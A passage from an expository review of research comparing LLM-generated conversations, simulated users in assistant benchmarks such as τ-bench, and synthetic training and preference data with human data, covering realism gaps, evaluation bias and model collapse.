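Status may matter too. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) simulated 1,270 conversations between people such as a school principal and a teacher. With most models, both speakers strongly adapted their style to each other. Speakers simulated by GPT models adapted less, on about four of eight features of style.

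### Therapy clients with steady emotions

Real therapy sessions are hard to share, so synthetic ones are attractive. For *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) generated 240 conversations to study what a chatbot could infer about its users. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played clients with profiles from a US health survey, and GPT-5.4 played a supportive chatbot that could not see the profiles. A psychotherapist reviewed the client prompt, which specified brief, casual messages, reluctance to share personal details and changes of mood. The researchers compared the simulated clients' words with those in HOPE, a collection of real counselling transcripts.

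Out of 21 personal attributes, such as age and occupation, an average of 9.0 came out in the synthetic conversations and 9.1 in the real ones, but the mix of attributes differed. The severity of a client's depression came out in 86% of synthetic conversations and 27% of real ones, while the client's sex came out in 25% of synthetic conversations and 86% of real ones. Real clients often reveal such facts in passing, for instance by mentioning their role in the family.

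For most features of language, Wang, Keedy and colleagues used the rank-biserial correlation. If one conversation is drawn at random from each collection, then

r = P(real one scores higher) − P(synthetic one scores higher).

For hedging (phrases such as "maybe" and "I guess"), r was −0.72, so the synthetic conversation hedged more in about 86% of such pairs, ignoring ties. Average arousal (how excited the client's words were) was nearly the same in both, but it changed more from turn to turn in the real conversation in about 96% of pairs (r = 0.92). How positive the words were also varied more in the real conversations, by about two standard deviations.

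Part of this gap may come from the way the researchers measured emotion. They looked up each word in a dictionary of emotional scores and averaged the scores for each turn. An average over more words varies less, and the synthetic clients wrote longer turns, but the researchers did not adjust for this. If word scores were independent, going from four scored words per turn to nine would cut the variation by a third, since √(4/9) = 2/3, even if the client's feelings did not change.

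The settings also differed, since the HOPE clients talked to human counsellors and the synthetic clients typed to a chatbot. Real people might also show less emotion with a chatbot. The prompt may have encouraged hedging, because it described someone who had not yet made sense of their problems. It is less likely to explain the steady emotions, because it explicitly asked for changes of mood.

### Groups that avoid conflict

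Bian and colleagues had their eight models write group chats in which each agent played a different role. They compared these with chats between pairs of crowd workers, who talked about assigned topics or played briefly described personas. The agents used fewer words of disagreement and negation than people did, and their tone was more positive. The agents also stayed on early topics. In one chat, an agent mentioned a park in the first turn, and the others kept talking about picnics and relaxing there without suggesting anywhere else.

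Two models trained to reason at length, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, produced conversations closer to those between people. The tone of o3's chats did not differ significantly from that of one of the two human collections. The researchers also used the small model Llama 3.1 8B to simulate groups of up to 32 members. As groups grew beyond about five members, the tone became more positive and members' contributions became more alike.

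Bian and colleagues mostly report whether differences are statistically significant. With about 179,000 synthetic utterances and 320,000 human ones, even a tiny difference can be significant, so the tests give little indication of how large the gaps are. The comparison with pairs also cannot show how a real group of 32 would behave. The agents spoke in a fixed order, so they could not interrupt each other, and they had little reason to fight because they had nothing at stake in the topics.

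In the study by Zhou and colleagues, bargaining agents with opposing private goals failed to agree 70% of the time, so models do not avoid conflict in every setting. A single writer or a friendly topic makes harmony more likely, and training may too. Bian and colleagues examined two datasets of rated answers that developers use to train chatbots, and found that the preferred answers were more positive in tone than the rejected ones. This fits their explanation that such training makes models too agreeable, but they did not test that explanation by training a model on different data.

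### Role-play over 23 turns

A conversation can also lose quality as it gets longer. Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025) tested this in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, using a negotiation exercise from a company that makes communication training. Professional designers had written the lines of the character trainees negotiate with. A version of Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on 90 of the company's scenarios, wrote an alternative line for each of 23 turns, given the background, the conversation so far and the trainee's next line.

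Thirty-eight participants each judged about half of the turns, choosing the line that fitted better and later rating both. Ratings of the human-written lines rose over the conversation, while ratings of the model's lines fell. On a five-point scale for overall quality, the model's lines fell by 0.029 points per turn relative to the human ones, or about 0.6 points between the first turn and the last. Ratings for naturalness and fit with the context followed the same pattern. The model initially made better use of the background information, but it gradually lost this lead.

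The participants' choices support the preference for human writing but not the decline. At 20 of the 23 turns, fewer than half chose the model's line. The share who chose it ranged from 5% at turn 12 to 68% at turn 19, with no significant trend. Lu and colleagues then had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, rate three more scenarios, and the widening gap was only marginally significant (p = 0.067).

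The human lines were polished scripts whose writers knew where the conversation was going, so the study compares a small model with professional authors rather than spontaneous speakers. It also measures something different from the child–adult comparison, because a well-written line can please a reader and still be unlike anything people say aloud.

### Adding disfluencies with a prompt

The lack of disfluencies is the easiest of these gaps to reduce. In *DRIVE*, Chavda, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) generated 3,500 conversations between drivers and an in-car assistant. GPT-4o wrote the scenarios, and a smaller model then alternated between the two roles. The researchers instructed the model to include repetitions, false starts, corrections and fillers such as "um" in the driver's speech.

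Two raters gave these dialogues 3.8 out of 5 for naturalness and conversations collected from people 3.6, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second test, the researchers used a program to insert disfluencies into the human dialogues, which then scored 3.6, while the model-written ones scored 4.2. Disfluencies seem to sound more natural when the model writes them as part of the sentence than when a program adds them afterward. But the same sample of model-written dialogues had scored 3.8 in the first test, so the ratings evidently depend on what else the raters are judging.

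Prompting a model to imitate speech can bring one kind of disfluency close to the human rate and leave another well below it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DUPLEXGEN*, had GPT-4.1 rewrite text dialogues in a spoken style. Fillers made up 3.5% of the users' words, close to the 3.9% in Switchboard's human conversations, but repetitions made up only 0.4%, compared with 1.4%.

Even if a synthetic conversation has the right number of fillers, its speakers may not respond to each other as people do. Bunzeck and Padovani review earlier work in which models' single replies to a child or parent looked reasonably human, but the differences grew when the models had to keep a conversation going. Zhou and colleagues asked their agents to be brief, but still found it hard to make them sound natural.

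### Learning from human conversations

Kim and colleagues studied when a listener should stay silent, say something like "uh-huh" or take over. They recruited 248 people to read utterances piece by piece and choose what an AI listener should do at possible breaks. Five people judged each utterance, and the researchers kept the distribution of their answers.

People wanted the listener to take over more often, and to give acknowledgements less often, in competitive conversations such as negotiations than in cooperative ones such as tutoring. The table shows these differences in percentage points, along with results for a model given only a prompt and for the same model after training on Switchboard and then on people's choices for 240 utterances.

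| Competitive minus cooperative | People | Prompt only | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking over | +5.6 | +0.8 | +5.2 |
| Acknowledging | −5.3 | +1.1 | −6.2 |

With only a prompt, the model behaved almost the same way in both kinds of conversation. Training on the small set of human choices largely corrected this. Training on Switchboard alone gave worse results on average than training on the human choices alone, although Switchboard is far larger. Natural conversation from one setting may not teach a model what people expect in another. However, the annotators judged text without hearing pauses or tone of voice, and they may expect different behavior from an AI listener than from a person.

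Bunzeck and Padovani instead trained a model on whole conversations. They took real transcripts of child–adult talk and wrote a prompt for each, with the child's age, the speakers, the number of turns and a model-written summary. They used about 5% of this data to fine-tune Qwen3-4B, a small model, to produce the original transcript from the prompt. They then generated 250 new dialogues from summaries such as one about a child who wants to keep a snail.

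Fragments made up 39.4% of the new utterances, almost the same share as in real talk with older children. Complex utterances fell to 8.6%, close to the rate for toddlers. A small model trained on real transcripts came much closer to human speech than GPT-4 had with a prompt, which suggests that training data mattered more than model size.

Bunzeck and Padovani have reported only the proportions of utterance types. They do not yet know whether the dialogues make sense or suit the child's age. At a lower temperature, some dialogues consisted entirely of single-word repetitions. Repeating "no" 50 times adds many fragments to the count, so a realistic proportion of fragments does not show that the child and parent are responding to each other.

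## Simulated users in tests of AI assistants

Developers also test AI assistants by having a language model play the human user. The pipelines in the previous section produce dialogues as data, but here the developer mainly wants a score for the assistant. If the simulated user doesn't behave like a real customer, the assistant can look better or worse than it is.

### The simulated-user loop

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a widely used test of this kind, with 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline. In one shop task, the user is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The test runs as follows:

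1. The simulated user reads this instruction, which the assistant cannot see, and writes an opening request.
2. The assistant asks questions, looks up orders and changes the shop's database, following a written company policy.
3. The simulated user sees the assistant's messages but not its work in the database, and replies until it outputs a stop signal.
4. A program checks whether the final database matches the one correct outcome and whether the assistant gave the user the required facts.

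The shop allows only one return or exchange per order. The assistant passes if it returns the water bottle, changes nothing else and mentions both amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. Yao and colleagues rewrote each instruction until only one outcome was possible, so a program could score the test without human judgement. As a result, Mei cannot lose interest, change her mind or settle for something else, as a real customer might.

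### How an over-helpful user raises the score

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between simulated and real users with an example of two customers who want to return something. The simulated customer starts with her full name, email address, order number and order date, so the assistant only has to process the return. The real customer writes "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah". The assistant then also has to find out who she is and what she bought, and each extra question is another chance to make a mistake.

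Suppose an assistant processes 90% of returns correctly once it has the details, and handles each question about a missing detail correctly 95% of the time. It will succeed with 90% of customers who give all the details at once, but with only 77% of those it has to ask for three details (0.9 × 0.95³). A developer who tests it only with customers who give all the details at once will overestimate how well it serves customers who leave some out.

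Small differences in wording can have a similar effect. In one task, a customer named Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier. When the assistant asked for a name and postcode, a human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". The assistant failed to identify the customer and asked again. GPT-4o gave the same two facts in complete sentences, and the assistant found the order immediately. The human participant's conversation took eight turns, and GPT-4o's took three.

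### People and simulators on the same tasks

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks, with three human conversations per task. They then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators, always with GPT-5.2 as the assistant. Four of the simulators, including UserLM-8b, were small models trained to imitate users or human conversation.

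The researchers compared behaviour on four dimensions:

- communication style, such as politeness and length;
- information pattern, or how much customers reveal and how early;
- clarification, which includes hedging, expressions of certainty and questions;
- error reaction, which includes frustration, accusations and changes of approach.

The table gives some of the largest differences.

| Dimension | Measure | People | Simulator |
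|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Turns of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Communication style | Turns with polite expressions | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Information pattern | Email addresses, order numbers and similar identifiers per turn | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8b) |
| Clarification | Turns with hedging | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Error reaction | Turns that change approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

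The researchers scored each pair of figures from 0 to 100 using the Dice coefficient, which is twice the smaller value divided by the sum of the two. For hedging, this is 2 × 7.3 ÷ (7.3 + 14.6), or about 67 out of 100. GPT-4o's scores averaged 84 across the measures of information pattern but only 32 across those of communication style. The customer who reveals everything at once clearly illustrates the problem, but GPT-4o differed from people much more in how it wrote.

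The error-reaction scores are the least certain. The researchers searched for particular words in every turn, whether or not the assistant had just made a mistake, so a customer who asks for a red suitcase "instead" of a blue one could count as changing approach.

The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. Zhou, Sun and colleagues conclude that simulators put the assistant in an "easy mode". Their behavioural results make this plausible, but they did not vary one behaviour at a time to measure how much each contributed to the gap.

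Human participants may also have made mistakes playing their roles. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar study with 18 of the shop tasks and examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. They blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulators. Some of the participants' mistakes, such as being ambiguous, are typical of real customers. But a real customer is unlikely to forget what she wanted to return, whereas someone following a page of instructions might.

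Simulated users do not always make a task easier. Seshadri and colleagues found that GPT-4o, as the assistant, succeeded in 31% of conversations with American participants on tasks where it had failed in all five runs with a simulated user. The researchers had chosen these tasks for their low scores, so some improvement was likely, and a sixth simulated run might have succeeded. On tasks where the assistant had succeeded in three of five simulated runs, it succeeded with only 39% of people.

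The measured success rate also depends on which model simulates the user. With the same assistant, it was 67.0% across all the shop tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the user and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Simulated results were also less accurate for some groups. Simulated and human success rates differed by an average of 20 percentage points for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 12 points for White speakers of Standard American English.

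### A lower score is not proof of realism

If ordinary simulators make tests too easy, a better simulator should lower the assistant's score. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) report such a drop in *Flipping the Dialogue*. They argue that models trained to be helpful, thorough and clear make poor simulated users, because people often put little effort into their messages and reveal what they want gradually. They trained UserLM-8b to predict the user's messages in about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. When it replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user in coding and mathematics tasks, the assistant's score fell from 74.6% to 57.4%.

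Naous and colleagues interpret this as a more realistic estimate. In the customer service tasks, UserLM-8b and the other three specialised simulators also gave success rates below the human baseline, but Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to trouble following complicated instructions. UserLM-8b sometimes stopped playing the user and introduced itself as the customer service agent. The success rate alone doesn't distinguish failures caused by a realistically vague user from failures caused by a simulator departing from its role.

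τ-bench's measure of success also differs from customers' judgments. People considered the task successful in 71% of the conversations that the program had marked as failures. In a third of the conversations it had marked as successes, they said the assistant had failed or only partly succeeded. The 63.6% and 77.8% therefore measure how often the assistant met the program's standard, not how often it satisfied customers.

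Replacing the program with a model would not solve this. When GPT-5.1 and people rated the same conversations, GPT-5.1 rated the assistant's human-likeness 1.11 points higher on average, on a three-point scale. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the assistant again, but was slightly less likely to rate the task as successful.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues also tried to make GPT-5-mini more realistic with a prompt that told it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration. On 50 tasks, polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But hedging rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the difference between simulated and human success rates grew. Correcting one behavior can therefore make another less realistic, though a test of one prompt on one model doesn't rule out that other prompts could work.

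### Customers who walk away

In these comparisons, both the simulators and the people were given their goals. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) instead used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom went on to pay. At several points in a conversation, a model playing the customer read the conversation so far and wrote the next message. Another model then rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

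The simulated messages scored higher than the real ones on average, by 0.09 for customers who eventually bought and by 0.40 for those who did not. Non-buyers resisted in 25% of their real messages and 14% of the simulated ones. A real non-buyer typically said "not now" and stopped, while the simulated one asked about the price.

Chen then changed the prompt to say that the simulated user could be uninterested or impatient. This cut the overall bias to about a fifth, but the difference between buyers and non-buyers hardly changed. Chen takes this as evidence that the problem is not just in the prompt. But even a perfect simulator would show some difference of this kind, because its only input is the conversation so far, which doesn't reveal who will eventually buy. Its messages would on average be too keen for the non-buyers and not keen enough for the buyers. The simulator's excessive keenness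 overall before the prompt change is better evidence of a fault.

### Measuring the distance between behaviours

To test an assistant for many kinds of user, a developer needs a simulator that varies as people do. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared 24 simulators with real ChatGPT users, using 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. A model summarised the user's goal in each conversation, and each simulator pursued the same goals with another assistant.

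The researchers measured the gap in three steps:

1. A model described the user's behaviour in each conversation, including how they made requests, gave background information and responded to the assistant. The description left out the topic and exact wording as far as possible.
2. A program converted the descriptions into embeddings and sorted them into 500 groups of similar behaviour.
3. The researchers compared the share of real users in each group with the share of simulated users.

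Fifteen people checked the groups. Each saw 25 sets of three descriptions and picked the description in each set that came from a different group. They were right 87% of the time, compared with 33% by guessing.

For the third step, the researchers used Jensen–Shannon divergence and a related measure, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P(c) is the share of real users in group c and Q(c) the share of simulated users, then

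KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(c) × log(P(c)/Q(c)).

Let P be the distribution of real users' behavior and Q the distribution of simulated users' behavior. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from Q is large when real users often do something that simulated users rarely do. Swapping P and Q detects behavior that is common among simulated users but rare among real ones. Jensen–Shannon divergence reflects both problems.

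The table shows Jensen–Shannon divergence from the original users. The first row compares them with other real users who had similar goals.

| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.423 | 0.608 |

Even the best simulators differed from real users much more than real users differed from each other. Larger models were not consistently better, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama did worse than the 8-billion-parameter one. UserLM-8b came closest to real users on writing, but its training data overlapped with the conversations in the test.

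Part of the gap may be due to the real users having talked to ChatGPT and the simulated users to a Qwen model. People respond to what an assistant writes, so the same person might have behaved differently with Qwen. The comparison between two sets of real users does not account for this, because both sets had used ChatGPT.

Mehri and colleagues also looked at which behaviours Gemini 3.1 Pro got right when it simulated people who wanted code:

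- captured: asking for alternatives, rejecting proposed solutions and pointing out errors;
- missed: terse messages, businesslike exchanges and blunt commands;
- invented: excessive enthusiasm and thanks, along with frequent greetings and farewells.

Gemini could therefore disagree with an assistant about code, unlike a simulator that always agrees, but it was rarely as curt as many real users are when they disagree.

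Combining simulators helped a little. When the researchers chose at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation, the divergence fell to 0.226 on coding and 0.459 on writing. A mixture can help when one simulator shows a behaviour that the other lacks, but not when both lack it. Many of the simulators resembled each other, which limits the benefit. Gemma 4 31B behaves similarly to Claude Haiku 4.5 but is a better simulator, and adding Haiku to it raised the divergence on coding from 0.297 to 0.346.

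### Judging like a searcher and behaving like one

A model can recognise a good answer without asking for it the way a person would. In *AUTOSIM*, Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026) tested both abilities in conversational search, where people look for information over several messages. They used three public collections in which assessors for NIST, the US standards institute, had graded passages for relevance. The human messages came from the collections' organisers, so they are only a stand-in for messages from ordinary searchers.

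To test judgement, the researchers built 12 search systems of varying quality. Their simulator, AutoSim, read the top five passages from each system and rated how satisfied the user would be. The researchers then compared its ranking of the systems with the ranking based on NIST's grades, using Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs.

Twelve systems form 66 pairs. Tau was 0.91 on two of the collections, which means the two rankings agreed on about 63 pairs and disagreed on three. On the third it was 0.66, which means they agreed on about 55 pairs and disagreed on 11. Agreement was just as good when the researchers removed the description of the user, so it came from the model's ability to judge relevance and not from imitating a particular user.

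AutoSim's own messages were much less human, averaging 37.5 words compared with 12.8 for people. Human searchers left out what the conversation had already made clear, while AutoSim wrote polite, complete requests. Its queries almost never retrieved the same passages as the human ones.

A model's good record at judging relevance is weak evidence that it can play a user. To judge relevance, it only has to compare a question and a passage it has been given, but to write a user's next message, it has to decide what a person would bother to ask and what they would leave out.

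The difference also affected the evaluation results. On the 2024 collection, the researchers gave human and simulated queries to a simple keyword search and scored the top five results from 0 to 1. The average was about 0.02 for human queries and 0.15 for AutoSim's. Human queries found nothing relevant in 86% of cases, and in 57% of those, AutoSim's query found something relevant. A developer could rank the search systems correctly with AutoSim's judgements and still badly misjudge how well any of them served people. The gap might be smaller for a system that uses the earlier conversation to fill in what a short query leaves out.

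### What training changed and prompting did not

Zerhoudi and colleagues first tried to fix AutoSim's messages with better prompts. They measured progress with a classifier trained to tell human messages from simulated ones. Its AUC is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen simulated message as more likely to be simulated than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

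| Method | Classifier score (AUC) |
|---|---|
| Default prompt | 0.88 |
| Best result from prompting | 0.84 |
| Fine-tuning on human messages | 0.45 |
| Fine-tuning plus four further rounds | 0.42 to 0.50 |

Prompting could easily shorten the messages. When the researchers included real examples in the prompt, the average length fell to 12.3 words, but the classifier still scored 0.94. A short query can still be for the wrong thing, and even the nine-word queries produced by one prompt returned search results that were clearly too good.

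The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on human messages from the collection. In each further round, the model wrote several versions of a message, the classifier picked the most human-looking ones, and the researchers trained the model on those and then updated the classifier. The table suggests that most of the improvement came from training on the human messages, since the classifier was already at chance level before these rounds.

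With the fine-tuned simulator, the overestimate of search quality shrank from 0.136 to 0.014, and the remaining 0.014 could be due to chance. The simulator's mix of new requests, refinements and feedback was also close to the human mix. The researchers had not trained it to produce accurate search scores, so this is good evidence that more realistic behaviour improved the evaluation.

Three people also tried to pick out the human in 30 pairs of conversations. They were right 28 to 30 times with the default simulator and 4 to 11 times with the fine-tuned one, where guessing would give about 15. The person who was right only four times evidently noticed a difference and mistook the model for the human. The researchers conclude instead that people could not tell the fine-tuned simulator from a human.

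*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) also found that training mattered more than general ability. The training rewarded a model for replies that a judge found hard to distinguish from a particular real user's, which made its replies more human-like. GPT-5 and another very large model, neither trained this way, did little better than a basic 8-billion-parameter model.

### Ranking assistants with imperfect users

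A simulator that overestimates two assistants may still show which is better. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), simulators received profiles of real users, including their background and writing style, and rated assistants for mathematics tutoring and document writing. On both tasks, their ratings had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with people's ratings. This is high enough to be useful for a first comparison of many assistants, but simulators could still rank two similar assistants in the wrong order.

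A ranking can also be wrong when the simulated users sound natural. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced ten faults into simulated users, such as favouring one assistant or approving broken work. They applied evaluation methods from three earlier projects, including *SimulatorArena*. Each project's methods detected only five or six of the faults, and none detected the favouritism. Combined scores were higher for simulated users who approved broken work than for those who did not.

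Zhou, Hsu and colleagues developed their own set of measures, which detected all ten faults. They had chosen the faults themselves and counted a fault as detected if any one measure responded to it, which makes the result less impressive. When half or fewer of the simulated users approved broken work, their measures of overall user behaviour could not reliably distinguish that group from a normal one.

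They also compared six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people worked with an assistant to make things such as web apps and games. The simulator from *SimulatorArena* produced the ranking of assistants closest to the one based on real users' reactions. The researchers' own simulator was best at reproducing how those users behaved.

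## Effects on trained models and on benchmarks

Differences between model-made and human data matter only if they change the results of using the data. *Under the Surface* (Das, de Langis and colleagues, 2024) calls flaws in the data first-order effects and their consequences for systems trained on it second-order effects. A large flaw can have small consequences. A system that sorts complaints by topic may learn well from synthetic complaints that are too polite, but a system that must recognise anger probably won't.

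### Replacing human training data step by step

Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, measured the effects of replacing human annotation with language-model data in two tasks. The tasks were fact verification, which means deciding whether a text supports a claim, and question answering based on a text. They used four datasets for each task, covering subjects from science to children's stories.

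For each human-written claim or question, Ashok and May prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo with three human-written examples to write a synthetic one about the same text. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, on training sets of equal size with increasing shares of synthetic data, and tested each version on human-written claims and questions.

On all eight datasets, purely synthetic data gave worse results than the same amount of human data, but on most, performance fell only slightly until 90% of the data was synthetic, and then dropped sharply. The table shows this for question answering, using BLEU scores, which measure from 0 to 100 how many word sequences an answer shares with the reference answer.

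| Dataset | All human | 90% synthetic | All synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 47.9 | 44.5 | 18.2 |
| FairytaleQA | 39.3 | 38.1 | 30.1 |
| QAConv | 35.1 | 34.8 | 30.2 |
| ROPES | 67.0 | 71.0 | 62.1 |

Ashok and May then found that replacing 125 examples in a fully synthetic training set of 5,000 with human ones improved the results on every dataset. Averaged over three runs, the BLEU score rose from 28.4 to 36.9 on FairytaleQA and from 59.6 to 69.5 on ROPES. The exact figures are noisy. On CoQA, the average was 38.4 with 125 human examples but 30.3 with 250, and the extra human examples are unlikely to have caused the drop.

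### What 200 human examples are worth

To compare the value of the two kinds of data, Ashok and May trained models on synthetic datasets of different sizes and fitted a curve to the results:

y = a₀ + a₁ ln x

Here x is the number of synthetic examples and y is the model's performance. They then added 200 human examples to a synthetic dataset, measured the new performance y\*, and used the curve to find how large a purely synthetic dataset would have to be to match it:

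x\* = exp((y\* − a₀) / a₁)

The table shows how many extra synthetic examples this would take. The estimates vary with the size of the original synthetic dataset.

| Dataset | Median | Mean | Middle half of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| WANLI | 16,905 | 17,671 | 9,711 to 22,931 |
| ROPES | 6,006 | 17,333 | 3,623 to 21,944 |
| FairytaleQA | 36,901 | 281,951 | 15,129 to 813,135 |
| FEVER | 237 | 1,155 | −1,400 to 7,073 |

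The numbers are so large partly because each further gain requires multiplying the amount of synthetic data. If each doubling adds one point, a gain of four points takes 16 times as much data. A small error in the estimated gain per doubling therefore changes the result a great deal, and Ashok and May advise against taking the FairytaleQA figures literally. On FEVER, extra data, whether human or synthetic, soon stopped helping, which explains the low and even negative estimates.

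By the WANLI median, adding human examples is the cheaper way to improve the model if each costs less than about 85 times as much as a synthetic one (16,905 ÷ 200). On FEVER, each human example must cost less than about 1.2 times as much.

### What the last human examples supplied

The sharp drop at the end may occur because the model needs a few human examples to learn the dataset's conventions, such as how long an answer should be. Synthetic answers tended to be longer than human ones, and BLEU penalises extra words. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the human examples carry some essential human judgement.

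Ashok and May also checked how often the reference answer contained the model's answer, and how often the model's answer contained the reference. On CoQA, removing the last human examples lowered one of these figures from 50% to 26% but left the other at 58%, as one would expect if many answers were still right but had the wrong length. On QAConv and ROPES both figures fell, so length cannot be the full explanation.

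Ashok and May also trained models on two fact verification datasets and tested them on a third, which had its own conventions. Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 7.4 percentage points as the training data went from all human to all synthetic, but the decline was gradual, with no sharp drop at the end. Human data was therefore still better even when it could not teach the conventions of the test, but a small amount of it no longer had an outsized effect.

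This gradual loss is the better evidence that the synthetic data lacked something. Synthetic examples stayed closer to the wording of the source text than human examples did, so a model trained on human examples may get more practice at recognising the same idea in different words. Ashok and May compared the kinds of mistakes the trained models made but found no clear pattern.

People also contributed more than "purely synthetic" suggests. The prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo included human examples, and the researchers specified whether each claim should be true or false. Without that instruction, about 90% of the model's claims were true, compared with 33% to 60% in the human datasets. The main results held when GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the data, but these models are also from 2023 and 2024, and the gap may be smaller with current ones.

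### Model collapse

A related worry is that models will increasingly learn from text that earlier models wrote. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, used its output to train the next version, and repeated this several times. The models got worse, which the researchers call model collapse. When they kept 10% of the original data in each round, the decline was minor.

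When models are trained on other models' output, rare material disappears first. If one text in 1,000 expresses an unusual view, a random sample of 1,000 texts has a (1 − 1/1000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of missing it. A model trained on that sample gets no example of the view to learn from, and neither do later models trained on its output.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that this setup was unrealistic because new text on the internet normally joins old text rather than replacing it. When they added each model's output to all the earlier data, their language models did not deteriorate. They also proved a version of this result for simple linear models. If each generation's data replaces the last, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If data accumulates, round i adds error in proportion to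 1/i², and the total never exceeds about 1.65 times the error from the first round.

Even without collapse, synthetic data can make a model worse. In *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026), language models trained on mixtures with 30%, 60% or 90% synthetic text stayed worse than one trained only on real text. Low-quality synthetic text did harm even when the model trained on real text afterwards. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reports that in linear models, even a small fixed share of poor synthetic data eventually stops further data from helping. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) concludes that repeated training cannot improve a model without a continual supply of real data, and *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied.

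### Preference labels for AI assistants

Fact verification has answers that people can check against a text. To train an assistant, developers also need to know which of two acceptable answers people prefer. They often fine-tune the model on the preferred answers first, then use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes each preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. For each pair, DPO minimises

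loss = −log σ(βΔ)

Here Δ is the increase in the preferred answer's log-probability during this stage minus the increase in the rejected answer's. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. If the annotator had chosen the other answer, training would push the model in the opposite direction, whether the annotator was a human or a language model.

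Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, asked whether human or synthetic preference data gives better value for money. They estimated that a human comparison costs $1.30 and a synthetic one about one cent, so $100 buys 76 human comparisons or roughly 9,800 synthetic ones. They trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to give helpful answers or to summarise Reddit posts. They then measured how often another language model judged the trained models' answers to be better than reference answers.

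Synthetic data was better value at every budget up to $1,000, but most of the improvement came from the first few hundred dollars. Spending more added little and sometimes made results worse. One model's win rate on helpfulness fell from 88% to 79% at $1,000, while the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.

Small amounts of human data from HelpSteer3, whose annotators followed explicit guidelines, did little to improve helpfulness, but $13,000 of it beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models. In summarising, human data never matched synthetic data. Llama 3.1 8B reached a win rate of 59% with $13,000 of human data and 72% with synthetic data. Qwen 2.5 7B's win rate fell from 41% before training to 20% after 230 human comparisons, then rose to 53% after 12,000.

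Banerjee and colleagues also tried spending 95% to 99% of $13,000 on human data and the rest on synthetic data. On average, no mixture beat the better of the two pure sources. This seems to conflict with Ashok and May, who found that a few human examples helped a great deal. Different scoring may be one reason. Ashok and May rewarded answers that matched human ones, so learning human conventions raised the score. A model judge may not reward those conventions, and may even give higher scores to answers that sound more like a language model's.

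The judge's choices seemed roughly in line with people's, though. On 50 helpfulness comparisons, it agreed with two of the researchers 72% and 76% of the time, while the two researchers agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summaries, it agreed with them 78% and 66% of the time, while they agreed with each other 60% of the time. These samples are small, and two researchers don't represent the assistant's users well.

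Human preference data can also record the wrong judgement. One of the datasets, SHP, infers preferences from votes on Reddit, where a comment can win because it is funny or because many people saw it. All three models gave less helpful answers after training on SHP. Choosing particular topics and filtering by score did not solve the problem.

### Choosing which comparisons people should label

A developer who can afford some human labels may do better by choosing carefully where to use them. Miranda and colleagues proposed in 2025 that people label selected comparisons and a model label the rest. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, extended this idea to people with different preferences. Their method looks for comparisons that the labelling model has probably got wrong, with this score:

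s = μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

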